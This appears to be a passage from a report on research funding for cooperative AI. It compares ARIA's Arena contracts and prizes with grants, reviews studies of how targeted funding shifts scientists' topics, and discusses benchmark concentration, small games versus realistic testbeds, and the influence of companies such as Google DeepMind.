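The delay also affects the tooling grants. ARIA said in February that it would judge funded tools partly by their rank in the Arena, how much they improve agents' scores and whether they improve each quarter. Tooling projects were to last three months to a year, and ARIA wanted the first agreements signed by 12 June 2026. A six-month project that started then would end before the Arena opens, and even a year-long project would have at most a few months of live results. ARIA can renew projects and has a small demonstration version of the Arena, but it may have to make its first renewal decisions without the evidence it planned to use.

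### Grants, contracts and prizes

ARIA and the joint call's funders pay for shared research tools through grants, contracts and prizes. The table compares the three. Its details on grants come from the joint call, and those on the Arena's contract and prizes come from the terms ARIA published in February and March.

| | Joint-call grant | Arena contract | Arena prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the money pays for | Planned research | The contractor's costs, after it has spent the money | A winning result |
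| Who owns the result | Normally the research institution | Anyone can use the new code; the contractor keeps its existing tools | The entrant, who must publish the winning agent's code to claim the money |
| Who maintains it | The research team, while the money lasts | The contractor, for up to three years | Nobody has to |
| Who can redirect it | The funder, mainly when deciding on renewal | ARIA, which chooses the challenges | ARIA can change the target, but not how entrants pursue it |

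Scaling Trust's own grants fall between the joint call's grants and the Arena contract. ARIA agrees milestones with each team and discusses progress every quarter, and together they can change the project's direction. ARIA normally requires teams to release their software under the MIT and Apache 2.0 open licences, which let anyone use, change and sell the code. The joint call's funders welcome open tools, but their published terms don't require teams to release them.

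Under the contract terms ARIA proposed in March, the contractor would release all new Arena code but keep ownership of its existing software, which ARIA would have the right to use to operate the Arena. If the Arena relied on a contractor's private simulator, another laboratory might be able to download most of the platform but still not run it. ARIA said it was willing to consider other arrangements, so the final contracts may differ. The safest choice would be to require a version that works with open components alone.

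Prizes could leave a similar gap in the supply of test partners. Only winners who claim their prize have to publish their agents, so a company whose agent is worth more than the prize could decline it and keep its code private. Losing agents are useful too. Researchers can still use Axelrod's second tournament because they have the weak programs as well as the strong ones. ARIA could pay a small fee to every entrant that publishes its agent after the season. At £5,000 each, 50 agents would cost £250,000, the same as one quarter's challenge prizes.

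Companies also pay for benchmarks. Snorkel AI, which sells data and evaluation services to AI developers, has committed $3 million to its Open Benchmarks Grants programme. A vendor like this has a commercial reason to prefer benchmarks that increase demand for the kind of data it sells. Researchers can still reasonably accept the money, but they should be free to publish results that are bad for the vendor or its customers.

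A contract is the best of the three methods for keeping a platform running, because ARIA can require monitoring, documentation and security fixes rather than rely on researchers to find time for them. But the Arena contract alone is worth more than the whole joint call, and ARIA risks spending that money on the wrong platform. The joint call's funders are giving smaller grants to several teams, so they can tolerate some failures, but they have no obvious way to maintain the testbeds that succeed. Setting aside 2% of the $10 million, or $200,000, would cover the upkeep of five testbeds at $20,000 each per year for two years after their grants end.

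## Do funders' priorities change what researchers study?

A funder can influence research by paying for chosen topics, by excluding others so that applicants change their plans, or by paying for an environment that later researchers use because it already exists. Each kind of influence needs different evidence. Finding out whether money changed anything requires comparing the researchers who received it with similar researchers who didn't. Exclusions mostly affect people who don't appear in any list of grants, because they never applied or their proposals failed. An environment can influence people who have never heard of its funder.

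### What it costs to change a scientist's direction

The most detailed estimate comes from medicine. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) studied funding calls from the US National Institutes of Health that set aside money for a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children. Myers used a text-comparison program to measure how similar each call was to scientists' earlier papers, then looked at who applied. If scientists apply to calls further from their past work only when those calls offer more money, the extra money indicates how much they dislike changing direction.

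Scientists strongly dislike changing topics. Myers (2019), in *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*, estimates that a scientist would need to expect about $4 million in funding to change topic by 30%, which is far more than the NIH awards through any of its common grants. Myers's online appendix gives the example of a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys and could easily run a similar trial of a dengue vaccine next. The virologist would need about four times as much expected funding to work instead on a vaccine for an HIV-like monkey virus.

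These figures don't apply directly to cooperative AI. Myers points out that single pieces of biomedical equipment routinely cost over $100,000, whereas a researcher who has trained reinforcement-learning agents can start experimenting with language models by paying only for access to one. The joint call's maximum of $1 million per project may therefore change what researchers study more than the same amount would in medicine, though nobody has measured this.

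Myers also examined what happens after scientists win a grant. Some parts of the NIH have more money than others, so two equally good proposals can have different chances of success. Myers used these differences to separate the effect of a grant from the quality of the applicant. Winners published more, and their papers were closer to the call's aims, but both effects faded after four to five years. Targeted calls may still be worth their extra cost, because they seem to attract more productive scientists.

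### Do researchers stay on the new topic?

Madsen and Nielsen (2024), in *Do thematic funding instruments lead researchers in new directions?*, studied 10,475 British grant recipients in physics, engineering and bioscience. They compared researchers whose funder had proposed the aims of the grant with similar researchers who had proposed their own. The first group changed topics more, but both groups tended to return towards their earlier work after their funding ended.

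The Research on Research Institute (RoRI) made a similar comparison in Norway and Switzerland. *Does targeted research funding reshape research landscapes?* reports no clear evidence that targeted grants led to larger changes than ordinary ones. Papers that acknowledged a targeted grant had a more distinctive focus, but the same researchers' work as a whole changed only gradually. Most lists of grant outputs include only the papers a grant produced, so judging a grant's influence from them would exaggerate it.

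How much funding changes what researchers study seems to depend on the programme's design. *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research* (Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues, 2026) found that American scientists with energy grants moved closer to the grant's topic than similar scientists without them. The effect was largest for ARPA-E, an agency that explicitly tries to attract newcomers to clean energy, and smaller for general calls.

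A Swedish study raises doubts about whether grant money itself changes what researchers study. In *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?*, Mancuso and Broström (2026) compared winners of targeted grants with rejected applicants and with similar researchers who hadn't applied. Winners and rejected applicants moved towards the topic of the call at about the same rate.

Suppose 20% of each group's papers are on the topic before the call. Afterwards, the share is 30% among both winners and rejected applicants, and 22% among people who didn't apply. The grants appear to have added eight percentage points if winners are compared with non-applicants, but nothing if they are compared with rejected applicants.

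One plausible explanation is that writing a proposal leads people to develop a plan they then pursue without the grant. In that case, a call with 100 applicants and ten grants could influence all 100. Another is that the applicants were already planning to change direction, in which case the call may have influenced none of them. Mancuso and Broström don't claim to have distinguished between these explanations. Their result also differs from Myers's, perhaps because medical research is harder to continue without a grant.

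No comparable study of cooperative AI appears to exist. The Cooperative AI Foundation made only three grants in 2024, which is too few for such a study, and a grant's outputs can't show what its recipients would have done without the grant.

### What entered and left the calls

The scope of funding for cooperative AI has certainly changed, as a comparison of the three calls shows.

| Call | Scope | Gained priority | Lost priority |
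|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, Foundation | Any cooperation problem involving AI, if the results could apply to the most advanced systems | – | – |
| 2025, Foundation | Eight listed areas | Measuring agents' cooperative capabilities and propensities | Fully cooperative settings; theory with very restrictive assumptions |
| 2026, joint call | Four clusters on the safety of agents with different principals | Realistic testbeds; shared systems for identity, reputation and commitment | AI that helps people cooperate; small games; agents not built on frontier models; tests of agents only alone or in pairs |

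Funders' priorities changed most clearly on AI that helps people cooperate. In *AI for Facilitating Human Cooperation*, part of its 2025 guidance, the Cooperative AI Foundation asked for tools to improve negotiation and collective decisions, and gave climate change and armed conflict as suitable subjects. A year later, the joint call did not cover such tools.

Funders also shifted away from reinforcement-learning agents. In 2025 the Cooperative AI Foundation accepted experiments with either language models or multi-agent reinforcement learning in its two priority areas, as long as applicants could justify applying the results to more advanced agents. In 2026 Schmidt Sciences and its partners asked for research on frontier-model agents under realistic conditions.

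The table compares calls from different funders, so the changes between 2025 and 2026 don't necessarily mean that the Foundation changed its mind. We also can't conclude that funders caused the field's move to language models. Park and colleagues' simulated town, Concordia and *Welfare Diplomacy* all appeared in 2023, and GovSim followed in 2024. The joint call required frontier models two years after that. Researchers' interest in language models seems more likely to have changed the calls than the other way around, though the 2026 money may now speed up the field's move.

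### What happens to excluded work?

A researcher whose topic is excluded can look for another funder, drop the topic or rewrite the proposal. Rewriting the proposal may change the research very little. For example, someone who studies the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma could give the players email accounts and describe the result as a simulated workplace.

The closest evidence on how researchers respond when funders disfavor a topic comes from a much harsher policy. In early 2025, US agencies reportedly began screening research grants for words such as "diversity" and "women". Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer (2026), in *Science under Threat?*, used 28,081 economics working papers to compare American universities that depend more on federal research money with those that depend less. At the more dependent universities, the share of papers using flagged words about gender, race or the environment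 fell by 2.5 percentage points relative to the others. If the policy had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 5% of the time.

Two further results suggest that economists were censoring themselves. The estimates were similar when Rohner and colleagues left out papers that acknowledged federal funding, so the direct loss of grants probably doesn't explain the decline. About half of the decline came from papers whose main question was about one of these topics, so economists were doing more than removing words from their abstracts. But when each author is classified by their own university, rather than by where most of the paper's authors work, the estimated decline is only 1.2 points and could easily be due to chance.

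The study shows that pressure on research topics may affect people who don't receive the money. It provides little evidence of how strongly a charity's exclusions affect researchers, because a researcher who ignores the joint call's exclusions risks only a rejected proposal, whereas the US National Science Foundation had reportedly cancelled or suspended 1,996 grants by January 2026.

There is also a good argument for narrow calls. The Cooperative AI Foundation's broad call in 2024 attracted mostly unsuitable proposals. It didn't produce a wide range of fundable research, and many applicants wasted their time. The Foundation reported many strong proposals after it listed specific areas.

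Still, we can't attribute the improvement to the narrower scope, because the application process changed at the same time. "Strong" also partly means close to the Foundation's priorities, so applications could look stronger because researchers had stopped submitting unusual ideas. To find out, someone would need to compare the ideas submitted under both calls, including those the Foundation rejected.

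### When an environment becomes the default

Funders have long used shared tests to influence machine learning. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) traces the field's reliance on benchmarks to government funders who, after disappointing progress in the 1980s, wanted a better way to judge what their grants had achieved. Researchers then had a reason to work on whatever the benchmark measured.

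Koch and colleagues analysed which datasets researchers used for 133 machine-learning tasks, such as recognising faces or translating text. They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when researchers use all of a task's datasets equally often and 1 when they use only one. After adjusting for the size and age of each task, the coefficient rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020. By 2020 the median was 0.60. A task with five datasets would have this value if one dataset accounted for 68% of uses and the other four for 8% each.

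Creating more datasets didn't prevent this concentration. In the median task, researchers had made 62.5% of the datasets specifically for that task, but 57.8% of papers used datasets borrowed from other tasks. Funders who pay for several new testbeds can't assume that researchers will use them all. Language research was an exception, with less borrowing and a slower rise in concentration, possibly because text datasets are easier to make. Simple text games for language-model agents are also easy to make, but a realistic market with thousands of agents is hard to build, so researchers seem likely to concentrate on a few large testbeds.

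Datasets from just twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all uses. In face recognition, four of the eight leading datasets were funded entirely by companies, the US military or the Chinese government. Koch and colleagues argue that this could let a few institutions shape the research agenda, but say proving it is beyond the scope of their study.

In cooperation research, the StarCraft challenge affected what researchers tested, whatever their funders wanted. It was the dominant environment in the papers that Gorsane and colleagues reviewed, and agents could do well on many of its maps without seeing their allies or enemies. Much of the work on team play was therefore testing something other than what the researchers intended.

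At least three later papers have used GovSim, the grant-supported fishing simulation: Curvo and colleagues' replication and the two 2026 studies mentioned earlier. All three keep GovSim's basic question of how a group can avoid exhausting a resource that regrows. This doesn't prove that the Foundation's grant influenced them, because the Foundation was only partly responsible for GovSim and the later researchers might have studied the same question in another environment. Counting every citation wouldn't settle whether the grant had an influence, and it would overstate GovSim's use because many papers cite an environment without running it.

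Even without paying for a new environment, funders can encourage researchers to keep using an established one. In its 2025 guidance on propensities, the Cooperative AI Foundation said that using an established benchmark would often be efficient if it measured the right property precisely enough. Reusing benchmarks makes results easier to compare and saves money, but it also gives the first adequate benchmark an advantage over a better one that arrives later.

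### Small games or realistic testbeds?

The joint call's exclusion of "toy systems" matters because small games have produced much of what we know about cooperation. The funders acknowledge this progress, but they want to study behaviour that small games leave out. For example, Bansal and colleagues found in Magentic Marketplace that shopping agents usually accepted the first proposal they received. That bias couldn't appear in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which has no offers to compare. A two-player game also can't reveal a failure that happens only when hundreds of agents use the same tools or remember the same false rumour.

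Small games are much cheaper. CoopEval's results come from more than 50,000 decisions. If each used 5,000 tokens at the illustrative price of $2 per million, the study would cost about $500. The comparison of four sets of market rules described earlier would cost $240,000 at the same token price. A team that can afford only one such comparison can't easily check whether its result depends on the prompt.

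Causes are also easier to identify in a small game. Because CoopEval changes only the mechanism, the higher scores with contracts must come from the contracts or from how the experimenters implemented them. Its theorem also rules out the possibility that the models failed under reputation because the game made cooperation irrational. In a large market, agents might cooperate more because of contracts, better search results or the collapse of a dishonest seller, and researchers may struggle to tell which.

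The joint call draws on this tradition. Its section on commitments cites Tennenholtz's 2004 work for the idea of delegating to an agent whose code others can check. In the post introducing CoopEval, Tewolde plans to extend the same comparisons to games with hidden information and markets for agents. Tewolde also proposes "mechanism cards", which would list what each mechanism requires, what theorists have proved about it and how it has failed in tests. A card based on small games could give testbed builders specific predictions to check, so the two approaches work well in sequence.

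On balance, excluding small games from this call is reasonable. A doctoral student can run a small game without a large grant, while very few groups can afford a realistic market. The Foundation also still supports small games through Tewolde's fellowship. The exclusion would do more harm if every funder copied it, because researchers would have expensive results and fewer tools for explaining them.

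### The influence of companies

Company products and software may influence the field more than any of these grants. Google DeepMind built Melting Pot and Concordia, and Microsoft built Magentic Marketplace. The Foundation then supported contests in both of DeepMind's environments, so its money helped spread tools that a company had already chosen to build.

Deployed agents can also attract researchers quickly, because a researcher can start downloading posts on the day a platform opens, while a grant takes months to arrive. One of the Moltbook datasets described earlier covers the platform's first month, whereas the joint call still had no public list of awards about six months after it opened. Moltbook data was free and novel, so its popularity doesn't prove that deployment always matters more than funding.

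The joint call is partly a response to companies' decisions. It gives preference to strengthening existing protocols such as A2A, which Google launched in 2025. This is practical, but it means companies' early design choices determine which problems researchers work on.

Google DeepMind also helps to fund the call. Schmidt Sciences names three papers that inspired it, one each from Google DeepMind, ARIA and the Cooperative AI Foundation. All three organisations back the call, so the funders drew heavily on their own accounts of what matters. Two of them are also linked through Thore Graepel, a Google DeepMind scientist who joined the Cooperative AI Foundation's board of trustees.

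A developer's involvement can help because the developer knows which products are coming and how its agents behave in use, and it may be able to give researchers access to models they couldn't otherwise study. But it may prefer questions whose answers help it sell agents safely over questions about whether it should sell them or how much power it should have.

The joint call excludes work on unequal access to agents and the concentration of power, which could include the power of large developers. Schmidt Sciences describes that work as a separate agenda, and there is no public evidence that Google DeepMind asked for the exclusion. The funders also invite researchers to look for weaknesses in A2A, and the findings could embarrass Google. Even so, a company's influence on a call could be hard to see, because the effect may be that nobody proposed certain topics. Research on the power of AI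 developers would be more credible if its funder didn't develop agents.
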